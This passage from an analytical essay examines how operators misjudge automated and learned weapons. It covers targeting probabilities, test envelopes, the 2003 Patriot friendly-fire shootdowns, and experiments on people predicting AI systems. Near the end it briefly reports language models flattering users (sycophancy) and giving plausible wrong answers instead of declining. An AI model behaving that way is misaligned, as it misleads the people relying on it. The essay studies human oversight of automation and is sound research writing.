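chance of landing within *r* metres = 1 − 0.5^((*r*/5)²)

If the bomb is fuzed to explode on impact, it disables the truck from up to 8 metres away, and it has an 83% chance of landing that close. If 95% of bombs explode as they should, the planner can expect one bomb to disable the truck 79% of the time.

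The nearest house is 120 metres from the truck. A collateral damage table lists, for each warhead and fuze, the distance within which the blast and fragments exceed an agreed level of risk to people. Suppose this is 200 metres for the impact fuze and 60 metres for a delayed fuze, which detonates the bomb after it has buried itself. The planner can protect the house by choosing the delayed fuze, but a buried bomb disables the truck only from within 4 metres, so the chance of success falls to 34%. Four such bombs would raise it to 81% if their errors are independent, but the people in the house would face the risk from four explosions.

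The chain works because the physics changes little from one war to the next and because somebody has already chosen the truck. Both tables start from a known aim point, but a learned seeker selects its own. A planner would need to know how likely the seeker is to select each object in the area before using the tables to estimate the damage around that object.

That first step also requires facts that can't be learned on a test range. If a weapon passes 40 civilian vehicles on its way to the target and has a 0.5% chance of attacking each one, there is an 18% chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle before it reaches the target. With 400 vehicles the chance is 87%. The weapon is the same in both cases, so the planner also needs to know how many civilian vehicles are on the route.

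Sending more autonomous weapons may also help less than sending more bombs, because the four bombs had independent random errors, while four seekers running the same software may all mistake the same tractor for a tank.

### Replacing the tables for a learned weapon

The operating envelope is the nearest counterpart to a table's row and column headings. Testers establish it by choosing the factors they expect to matter, such as light, rain, distance and jamming, and running trials at several settings of each. The weapon may work well outside the envelope, but nobody has evidence that it does.

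For a learned system, the envelope is hard to map because conditions can interact. A seeker may work in low sun and on wet roads but fail when the two occur together. Ten factors with three settings each make 59,049 combinations. Combinatorial testing, one of the methods the manual lists, can include every pair of settings at least once in about 15 well-chosen trials. This works well for finding a fault that always appears when two settings are combined, but one trial per pair will usually miss a fault that appears once in a hundred encounters.

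The user then has to recognise whether current conditions fall inside the envelope. An engineer might define its edge by the contrast between a vehicle and its background, measured in pixels. An operator can't measure that, but can see fog or notice that vehicles are the same colour as the field. The envelope has to be described in terms of what the operator can see, even if that is less exact.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, doubts that a weapon's own warnings to its operator will be dependable. The paper describes a sensor that reports 95% confidence that it sees an enemy truck. Cardboard cut-outs of wheels might produce the same 95%, and so might fog, if it made the model mistake every vehicle for a truck.

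The manual requires "model cards", short documents that describe a model's capabilities, limits and measured performance. They go into the test strategy, which mainly serves the people who run and oversee the programme. An operator needs a shorter version with the error rate for each condition that a person in the field can recognise, the number of trials behind each rate, and a list of what the tests did not cover. Devitt cites research suggesting that a range shows decision-makers how strong the evidence is, and that practising with uncertain information beforehand helps them decide faster under pressure. An error rate of "between 1% and 6%" may therefore be more useful to commanders than "3%", if they have practised with such ranges.

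Each known failure should have its own warning. An operator can do almost nothing with "Reduced performance in agricultural areas." If the warning is "Attacked covered tractors in 9 of 60 trials, so don't release where farmers are working," the operator knows what the weapon attacked, how often it did so and how to avoid it.

Simulator training can show operators what those failures look like, but only if the simulated seeker makes the same mistakes as the real one. Even then, a trainee may never see the rare errors, just as a drone crew may not see them in its first 50 flights. Instructors can add failures, but they must then tell trainees the true rate, or trainees will learn to expect errors far more often than they occur.

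Finally, users need to know when the weapon has changed since testing. This matters much less for a bomb, because its warhead doesn't learn after it is tested. Under the manual, testers must record when and how often a model is retrained and watch for data drift, where inputs in the field start to differ from those in the tests. The manager must set out what will trigger new tests after fielding. Testers must also consider the effects of compressing a model to fit a smaller chip, since the compressed version may not behave like the one they tested.

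Practice may be less strict than the manual. GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. Ten projects out of several hundred are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, without monitoring for drift, no one can tell the operators that their error table is out of date.

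Operators also need people to teach them. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that good testing practice helps operators understand a system's strengths and limitations. He expects staff shortages to make it harder to teach the force about AI. As of February 2026, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

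### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", a document that would settle beforehand what an autonomous system may do while it is out of contact or acting too fast for anyone to intervene. A commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people with operational experience. It would describe the system and its vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather for which the commander has assurances, and the authorised missions. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's, and specify what records the system must keep for later review.

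The commander would rehearse in a simulator before signing the directive. The simulator would slow down a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds, so that the commander could work through each decision, and speed up an undersea vehicle's long and mostly uneventful patrol, so that its decisions came close enough together to hold the commander's attention. In the field, the system would compare what it sensed with the scenarios in the directive, note any differences, and give the commander a record once contact resumed.

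Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. She acknowledges that these directives have been of some use, but that much evidence shows they fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and no conversation can cover every possibility. She warns that planning for war will be at least as hard to get right, though she thinks machines have an advantage because designers can limit their functions and they won't deviate from what the commander authorised. This could also be a weakness, because a doctor at the bedside can notice that a directive no longer fits the situation, while a weapon may not detect the change.

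Medicine also offers a standard for what commanders should be told. A patient's consent carries little weight if the doctor withheld important facts, and Devitt argues that a commander who received only partial information can't bear moral responsibility for the result. Her indicative list of what a directive might contain doesn't include measured error rates, the number of trials or the software version. A commander could therefore sign a directive that looks thorough and still have the wrong failure rate for that day's weather. These items would be easy to add, but it's unclear whether directives would improve anyone's forecasts, since Devitt proposes them only as a method to consider.

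### What drops out on the way

Testers have a practical reason to pool their results, because measuring the error rate separately in each condition takes many flights. For example, four kinds of weather and three kinds of terrain, each with and without jamming, make 24 combinations, so 480 flights allow 20 for each. Twenty flights without a failure only show that the error rate is below about 14%. Showing that it is below 1% in every combination would take 7,200 flights without a failure. Pooling all 480 flights gives a much more precise figure, but it can hide a condition in which the weapon fails often, as the 2% average did in the snow example. Simulation can replace some of the missing flights if testers have checked the simulator against real flights.

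Test results lose their caveats as people summarise them. A test report might put a seeker's accuracy at 98% "in daylight, against uncovered vehicles, within two kilometres, without jamming". The programme office's briefing might shorten this to "98% in trials", and the planner's card to "98%". Each writer has a fair reason to shorten the text, but the planner, who sees none of the conditions, becomes the confident user in MacKenzie's certainty trough. Devitt's scheme has a similar weakness, because senior leaders would need only a summary of each directive.

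One possible remedy is to copy the munitions software, which gives planners a figure only after they enter a target and a fuze. Software for a learned weapon could require the weather, the terrain and the kind of cover before it displayed an error rate, and leave the rate blank if nobody had run trials in those conditions.

Secrecy can keep test results from the people who use the weapon. On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon's testing office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* describes. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the department issues after a background check. The department said adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The fear is reasonable, since an enemy who learned that a seeker fails under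 a certain kind of netting would know to buy it. American service members carry the card and may still be able to read the reports, but allied soldiers who use the same weapons may not.

Secrecy and contracts have also made the testers' work harder. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, GAO found that the reorganisation of the testing office restricted its staff's access to the secure rooms they need for classified work. The staff also went about two months without the central store of test data, because the order had ended the contract with the institute that managed it.

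A programme could classify the trial data and still release the warning drawn from them. A commander can obey "do not use against vehicles under netting" without seeing the test results. But the commander can't tell from the warning alone whether the seeker fails against them 3% or 40% of the time, and would need to know if no other weapon were available.

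## How do trained operators come to misjudge an automated weapon?

Operators rarely see trial data or meet the engineers who built their weapon, so they work out how it behaves from its screens, its manual and their training. In the 1980s the design researcher Donald Norman described the same situation with everyday products. The designer has one model of how the product works, and the user forms another. The only link between them is a third model, the "system image", which is everything the user encounters, including the controls, the display, the instructions and any training. If the system image is misleading or incomplete, the user fills the gap by guessing.

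Norman's example was his own refrigerator, which had one thermostat and a second control that divided the cold air between the freezer and the fresh food compartment. Turning either control changed both temperatures. But one control was marked for the freezer and the other for fresh food, so the refrigerator seemed to have two thermostats, and Norman couldn't predict what it would do even though nothing was broken.

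Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots in the 1990s, wrote about "automation surprises", in which a machine does what its designers built it to do but not what its user expects. A likely example is the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992, which killed 87 people. The pilots used the same knob to set the autopilot's descent angle or its vertical speed. Investigators couldn't prove what had happened in the cockpit, but a leading explanation is that the crew wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees and entered 33 while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, where 33 meant 3,300 feet a minute. At approach speed, 3.3 degrees would have meant only 800 or 900 feet a minute. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speeds with four digits.

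### Patriot before 2003

The US Army's Patriot system finds aircraft and missiles with a radar and shoots them down with interceptor missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that an engineer at the main contractor told him the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are easier to make.

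John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. His early studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised units against using that mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for semi-automatic control, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley thinks the war left the Army complacent about automatic mode.

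In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was again assigned to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, though batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. American units carried out 11 engagements, nine of them against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Board judged eight of these nine successful and the other probably so. The remaining two engagements destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

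### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Tornado jet was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence and killed both men on board the jet.

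The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply. Its criteria allowed for the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and were broad enough to fit a Tornado beginning its descent. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The board, which had the aircraft's data recorder, found that the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures, although the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American lobby group, describes the descent as much steeper than a normal landing.

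The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the specific threats from Iraq. The summary doesn't quote the crew, so any account of what they believed about the software's errors is an inference from their training.

The British board says the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different intervals, but neither source explains its figure. The board thought that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

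The crew probably had a wrong mental model, but they also lacked information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, which left them with a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They also lacked the codes for one of the identification modes that all coalition aircraft used. The encrypted mode was working at the battery, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault.

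Operators misunderstood what a missing reply to a friend-or-foe query meant. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted mode had performed very poorly in Iraq, which was "not exactly a surprise" because many training exercises had shown the same weakness. In Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), a former head of the Pentagon's testing office says that tests in the early 1990s had already revealed communications problems in telling friend from foe. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days the Board considered. If one friendly flight in 1,000 had failed to answer, about 41 would have been silent, compared with nine real ballistic missiles. Silence alone would then have been weak evidence that a track was hostile.

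Testers also knew that the software could misclassify objects. Hawley's 2007 report says that a series of operational tests had revealed the problem, but that information about it never reached operators' training or procedures. He is less certain who was at fault, writing that either the users were never told or they were told and took little effective action. The developers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but no test had checked whether they could.

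The Tornado's crew misjudged their own equipment too. The navigator had checked the identification switches at the right times, but the investigators found that some power failures might not show up in the cockpit. The crew could use the procedure for returning without working identification only if they knew the equipment had failed. The commander who reviewed the findings recommended changing the equipment so that any failure would trigger a cockpit warning.

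### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, some Patriot units wanted a second look before firing. They kept the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the software could pick a target but not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April the software reported a ballistic missile. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley writes that the missile didn't exist and that electromagnetic interference had produced the track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. In the last part of its flight the interceptor used its own seeker, which had no missile to find and locked on to an F/A-18 that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier.

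If Hawley is right, this was an automation surprise, because anyone who had the software's logic in mind could have predicted the launch from the order. He thinks the director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, what the order would cause. A better manual might help a director who didn't know, but it would do much less for one who forgot. The standby arrangement had also changed the effect of an old control, so that "ready", which sounds like a preparation, now triggered a launch. Neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board's summary states how long the director had, though Hawley describes decision times against ballistic missiles as very short.

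The official version differs. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the military investigation found that two Patriot batteries had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Its public summary didn't explain why. Hawley's own 2007 report also says that Patriot misclassified the aircraft and doesn't mention a false track. The difference affects what operators should learn, because a crew that knows Patriot can mistake an aircraft for a missile may still not expect it to show a track where there is no object.

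### How far to trust Hawley's explanation

Hawley blames both shootdowns mainly on decisions others had made years earlier. Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators without checking whether they could handle it. Crews then relied too heavily on the software, as in his view the Army had trained them to do.

The inquiries support parts of this. The British board and the Defense Science Board both found that the Army had taught operators to trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The F/A-18 case fits less well, because NBC News reports that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, although the summary gave no details. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical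 director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this recommendation hindsight bias. A December 2004 Washington Post article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, quotes a Central Command spokeswoman as saying that no disciplinary action was warranted.

Hawley was unusually well informed, because he had read the classified reports and interviewed people who knew the system. But he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so he had reason to see the shootdowns as confirmation. One investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The paper did predict the kind of error, but Hawley himself says that in his field this is much easier than predicting when or how often an error will occur.

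His evidence also comes from two failures, with no comparison group of more sceptical crews in the same position. It's unclear that a more sceptical crew would have held fire against the Tornado, because it would still have seen an apparent missile coming towards it, received no reply and had no wider view of the airspace. The case also doesn't show that people would have done better without the automation. The Defense Science Board counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its side had mistaken for an enemy missile site.

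How much trust Patriot deserved also depends on which error rate one uses. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one in roughly 20,000, but those two made up 18% of its 11 engagements. An operator looking at an apparent missile needs a rate closer to the second, though two cases are too few to estimate it well, and the 18% leaves out false alarms on which nobody fired. If there had been 400 enemy missiles and the same two errors, the share would have been about 0.5%. The Board said that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq, where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

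### What changes when the weapon has learned

Patriot's software followed written rules, and its designers could have worked out from the classification criteria that a descending Tornado with no working identification would meet them. So operators can badly misjudge a weapon even when it doesn't use machine learning.

Written rules have an advantage for training because their errors often follow a rule too. After the Tornado was shot down, an instructor could teach that the weapon may classify a friendly aircraft descending towards a battery as an anti-radiation missile. Trainees could then apply this lesson to aircraft they had never seen.

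Suppose a neural network did the classifying instead. It might mistake one type of aircraft for a missile at some angles and speeds but not others, with no pattern anyone could describe. Trainees who had seen 20 of these errors still couldn't predict the next one. Some learned errors do have a pattern, such as the seeker's mistakes in snow, and training can cover those. For the rest, an instructor can only give operators an error rate and tell them to look for independent evidence.

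In the UNIDIR study *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) says that systems that keep learning in use will need new training methods to help operators form suitable mental models and adjust their trust. A display that shows part of how the software reached its conclusion might help, but Puscas warns that such displays make the operator's job more complex and can weaken human control.

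In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) argues that to control an autonomous system, an operator must be able to predict how it will behave, including when it will fail, and correct it when it fails. He expects prediction to become harder as weapons become more complex. If training can't make up for that, safety depends more on the chance to intervene, which in the Tornado case lasted about a minute at most.

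### Did better training and interfaces help?

A common reply is that better training and displays would prevent such misjudgments, and policy demands for understandable interfaces rest on the same idea. The Airbus change shows how a display can help, because four digits are hard to mistake for an angle. Patriot's history after 2003 is a harder test of this idea.

The quickest remedy after a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18 was to restrict firing. The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get permission, so Hawley says the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. There were no more missiles to shoot down after the order, but similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

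The Army also changed the controls. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), another article by Hawley, describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby and requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is right, this would probably have prevented the launch, because an order to get ready would no longer have been enough to fire. It would have done much less for the Tornado, since by the British account the crew chose to fire. Weapon Safe gives operators the final decision but no new evidence about what they are shooting at. Hawley also thinks that having to consent to each engagement could overwhelm operators in a large missile attack.

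Training improved somewhat. Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system is not always right, adding incidents like those of 2003 to its courses, and teaching operators to question the software's classifications. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance wrote nearly 20 years after the Tornado shootdown that air defenders still pass on its lessons.

After a training period that ran to the summer of 2006, the Army tested a software upgrade intended to fix many of the problems seen in Iraq, along with a new coordination centre meant to give battalions a better view of the airspace. Hawley reported in 2007 that friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent" in the tests. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, so it was hard to tell whether poor results came from the new design or from inexperienced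 users. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use the upgrade than the Army's standard provided, and the Pentagon's testing director concluded the same about a later upgrade.

These results don't refute the reply, because the Army tried only part of the remedy. Hawley's team ran a demonstration course in which expert operators taught crew members from a working Patriot unit through deliberate practice. He reports good results, though his team had designed the course. Units could later acquire the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team considered most important. In 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were not much longer than before and that soldiers still left the job before becoming proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. This is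 a bad sign for weapons that use machine learning, because their errors are harder to script in advance.

Even an ideal training course would leave some problems unsolved. The general who asked for Hawley's assessment described the operators' job as nearly 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay alert to an automated system for that long. He also thinks it is difficult to use simulators to prepare operators for the extreme situations in which they are most needed.

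Similar failures occur outside the Army. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the Navy's investigation found the causes included a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

Hawley found an administrative reason why Patriot's training faults lasted so long. When an Army test revealed a fault in equipment, the programme manager had to produce a plan to fix it, and an independent evaluator monitored progress. Training faults had no such requirement. The evaluator could tell the commands responsible for training about a problem but couldn't make them respond.

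## How well do people predict learned systems in experiments?

In an experiment, researchers can give several groups the same machine, tell each group something different about it, and count how often each one predicts its behaviour correctly. Nobody can rerun the Patriot shootdowns with a better-trained crew to see whether it would have held fire. The main experiments on prediction used volunteers and harmless tasks, so they are better evidence about how people learn to predict a machine than about how soldiers would do it.

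### Fifty examples or a view inside

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested how well people could predict Vicki, a neural network that answers questions about photographs. They hired 280 online workers and showed each one 100 photographs paired with one question, such as "Is it raining?" Some workers forecast whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others forecast its exact answer, out of the 1,000 it could give. During the first 50 photographs, some workers were told right after each forecast what Vicki had done. The researchers then scored everyone on the last 50, for which no one got feedback.

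In the first task, Vicki answered correctly about 58% of the time, so a worker who always forecast success would have scored the same. Workers scored 63% without feedback and about 76% after receiving it. In the second task, feedback raised the score from 21% to 51%. Always naming Vicki's most common answer to the question would have scored 31%, so the workers had learned more than which answers were most common. For example, they had noticed that Vicki counted people badly and seemed to base its number on the general layout of the scene.

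Some workers also saw an explanation, either a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its five most likely answers or a map of the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the answer. Neither made a statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. The workers were spread over seven questions and many combinations of feedback and explanation, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But when the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see false patterns in the explanations.

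They also wrote programs to forecast Vicki's failures. A simple rule based on its confidence in its top answer was right 60% of the time, hardly better than always forecasting success. A small network that read all 1,000 of Vicki's scores was right 81% of the time. The internal scores therefore contained information useful to a designer, most of which was missing from the single confidence figure an operator might see.

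### A model that people can read

Networks that read photographs are hard to explain, and explanations might work better for a simpler model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a formula that added a fixed amount for each feature, including $350,000 per bathroom. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its result. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment. Differences in participants' behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

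In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. However, they followed that output no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version, although on ordinary apartments participants would on average have done better by copying the model.

The researchers then showed all participants a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

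Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible formula distracted people from the unusual apartments. In their fourth experiment they added a note pointing out those apartments, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People also corrected the visible formula's errors better in the third experiment, where they had estimated every price before they saw the model.

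An operator who understands how a seeker classifies vehicles may similarly fail to notice that the vehicle on the screen is unusual. A warning about unusual objects could help. Asking the operator to identify the vehicle before the display shows the seeker's classification could also help, but the crew may not have time for this.

A designer could not make a seeker's network as readable as that formula anyway. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 participants to work out the outputs of simple models, and found that accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. A modern image network performs millions of operations on each picture, so even an operator who had every weight couldn't follow the calculation.

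### An agent in a war game

Of these older studies, the one closest to combat used a strategy game in which a software agent chose what to attack. The agent had learned by playing 30,000 games, gaining points for damaging enemy forts and losing them for damage to its own side. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which of four areas of the map the agent would attack and then saw what it did.

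One group saw no additional information, a second saw maps of the features that most affected the agent's estimates, a third saw bars showing how many points of each kind the agent expected from each option, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. At the end, the fourth group was significantly better than the first at describing how the agent made decisions, but not reliably better at predicting its next move.

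On several decisions, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. In one case, 77% of participants were wrong. Many expected the agent to attack a weakened enemy tank that was threatening a friendly unit, but it attacked an enemy elsewhere on the map. On three other decisions, participants with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. Those without explanations could rely on a simple rule, such as "it attacks the weakest enemy", while those with both tried to take everything into account. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together, although participants had at least eight minutes per decision.

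The explanations did help a few people find a fault. The agent predicted heavy penalties for hitting friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy, because some of its random moves during training had hit its own side. Only eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. Finding such a fault helps a designer, who can retrain the agent, but is less useful to an operator who has to predict the next attack.

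Participants' accuracy did not improve over the 14 decisions, even though they saw the result each time. This doesn't contradict the Vicki result, because participants saw only 14 examples of very different situations, whereas Vicki's workers saw 50 photographs with the same question. The later decisions may also have been harder, which would hide any learning.

### Updates that make a better machine harder to use

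Once people have learned where a machine fails, an update can make that knowledge wrong. For *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) built an online game in which workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from a program called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could reject the advice and have the game compute the right answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a rule that workers could discover, such as always being wrong about blue squares.

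Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a new version that only removed errors, so that it might now fail only on *small* blue squares, and their scores improved. Others got a version that also made mistakes on objects the old version had classified correctly. These workers did worse than people who kept the old version, because they had to learn a new rule.

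Under these payments, an update can sharply reduce a worker's earnings. A worker who knows the old rule perfectly accepts only the 80% of advice that is correct and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose an update then moves every error to a different kind of object, and the worker keeps using the old rule. Out of 100 objects, the worker rejects 20 pieces of advice that are now correct and accepts 65 correct and 15 wrong ones, so the average falls to 0.2 cents. A newcomer with no mental model who accepted everything would earn 1 cent, more than the worker whose model is out of date.

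Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

The researchers calculated compatibility scores for models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, training each first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Overall performance improved every time, but the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version was wrong in 60% of the cases the old one had got right. This was a drastic increase in training data, and a smaller one might cause fewer new errors. The researchers also found that penalising new errors during training could raise compatibility, at first with little loss of performance.

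A tester could calculate the same score for a seeker by running both versions on the same recordings. An operator would find a list of the new errors more useful than the score, and much more useful than being told that accuracy had risen from 80% to 85%.

### What people infer from a language model's answers

Marvin's errors followed one rule, but language models can do so many different things that users have to judge most of their abilities from a few examples. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people do this. Online respondents estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people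 didn't change their estimate.

Respondents could be badly wrong when they judged one of a model's abilities from another. Some saw that the model Llama-2 (70B) had worked out an economic quantity correctly and became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong. The model also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording.

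A stronger model can therefore give worse results in use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students usually learn first. A user who has seen the second model solve advanced problems may trust it with all mathematics, and so get more wrong answers than from the first model, which they would use only for arithmetic.

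The researchers also tested whether stronger models mislead people more. They scored eight models from 0 to 1 on how well people's expectations would match the models' real answers. For a user willing to rely on a model that is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score, at 0.57. For a user who wanted to be 99% sure, which makes a wrong answer count 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 had the worst score. This second result is weak evidence because the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The scores also rely on estimates of people's expectations, made by a program that the researchers had trained on the survey.

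In a larger study of errors on easy questions, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gave 32 language models five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and science questions. They asked people how hard the questions were and compared these ratings with the models' results.

The models made more errors on questions that people found harder, so difficulty for people was a useful guide to the models' average performance. But the models were rarely reliable even on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and it was nearly perfect on almost no easy questions outside science. The newer models declined to answer much less often than the early ones and gave plausible wrong answers instead.

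A second group of participants checked the models' answers and often accepted wrong ones as correct, even on hard questions, where they had reason to be careful. These mistakes were rare only for easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to verify. Most participants were not experts, and an intelligence analyst checking a report in their own field might do better. The models date from 2020 to 2023, and the study excluded models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, so its error rates don't describe current systems.

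### Why the easy cases surprise people

These results suggest that people assume a machine that can do the hard version of a task can also do the easy one, an assumption that works fairly well for other people. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be closely linked, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also overestimated the agent's performance relative to their own. A study by Dreyfuss and Raux, which *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises, likewise found that people judged what a language model could do by what humans find difficult.

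This rule affects how much an operator infers from a trial. Suppose a seeker correctly identifies 20 out of 20 half-hidden vehicles at dusk. If a human gunner had done this, one could reasonably assume that the gunner would do at least as well with vehicles in plain view at noon. A learned seeker may do worse, for example if its training pictures contained very few vehicles in bright light. An operator may still feel sure that the seeker will work at noon, though the 20 successes don't establish that.

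An operator's sense of difficulty still has some value. Fog and distance make vehicles harder to recognise for people and usually for camera-based systems too. In the *Nature* study, software made more errors on average on tasks that people found harder, even though it works very differently from a brain. An operator may therefore rank conditions sensibly from easiest to hardest and still be wrong to assume that the weapon won't fail in the easiest.

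Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended these findings more than it has repeated the older experiments. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote instructions for a chatbot and forecast how strongly it would show traits such as empathy. Their forecasts correlated with the measured traits, but they greatly overestimated desirable traits and underestimated sycophancy, the tendency to flatter the user. The study measured the traits from activity inside the network rather than from conversations, so it does not directly show how well people forecast what the chatbot would say.

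*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) is a theoretical paper about systems whose accuracy varies sharply between similar-looking tasks. It argues that a model can be very accurate on average and still be hard to use well if users can't tell which tasks it will fail. The seeker with a 2% average error rate and a 12% rate in snow posed a simpler version of this problem, because the operator could see the snow.

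Experts may make the same mistake as the public. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses researchers who use language models in place of people in behavioural experiments. It warns that when a model answers like a person on one task, researchers may expect its performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would. A review it cites found that only one of 53 studies had compared models with people on new scenarios. Designers and testers who have watched a weapon succeed in many trials could similarly be tempted to expect that success to carry over to related tasks.

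### Is practice better than explanation?

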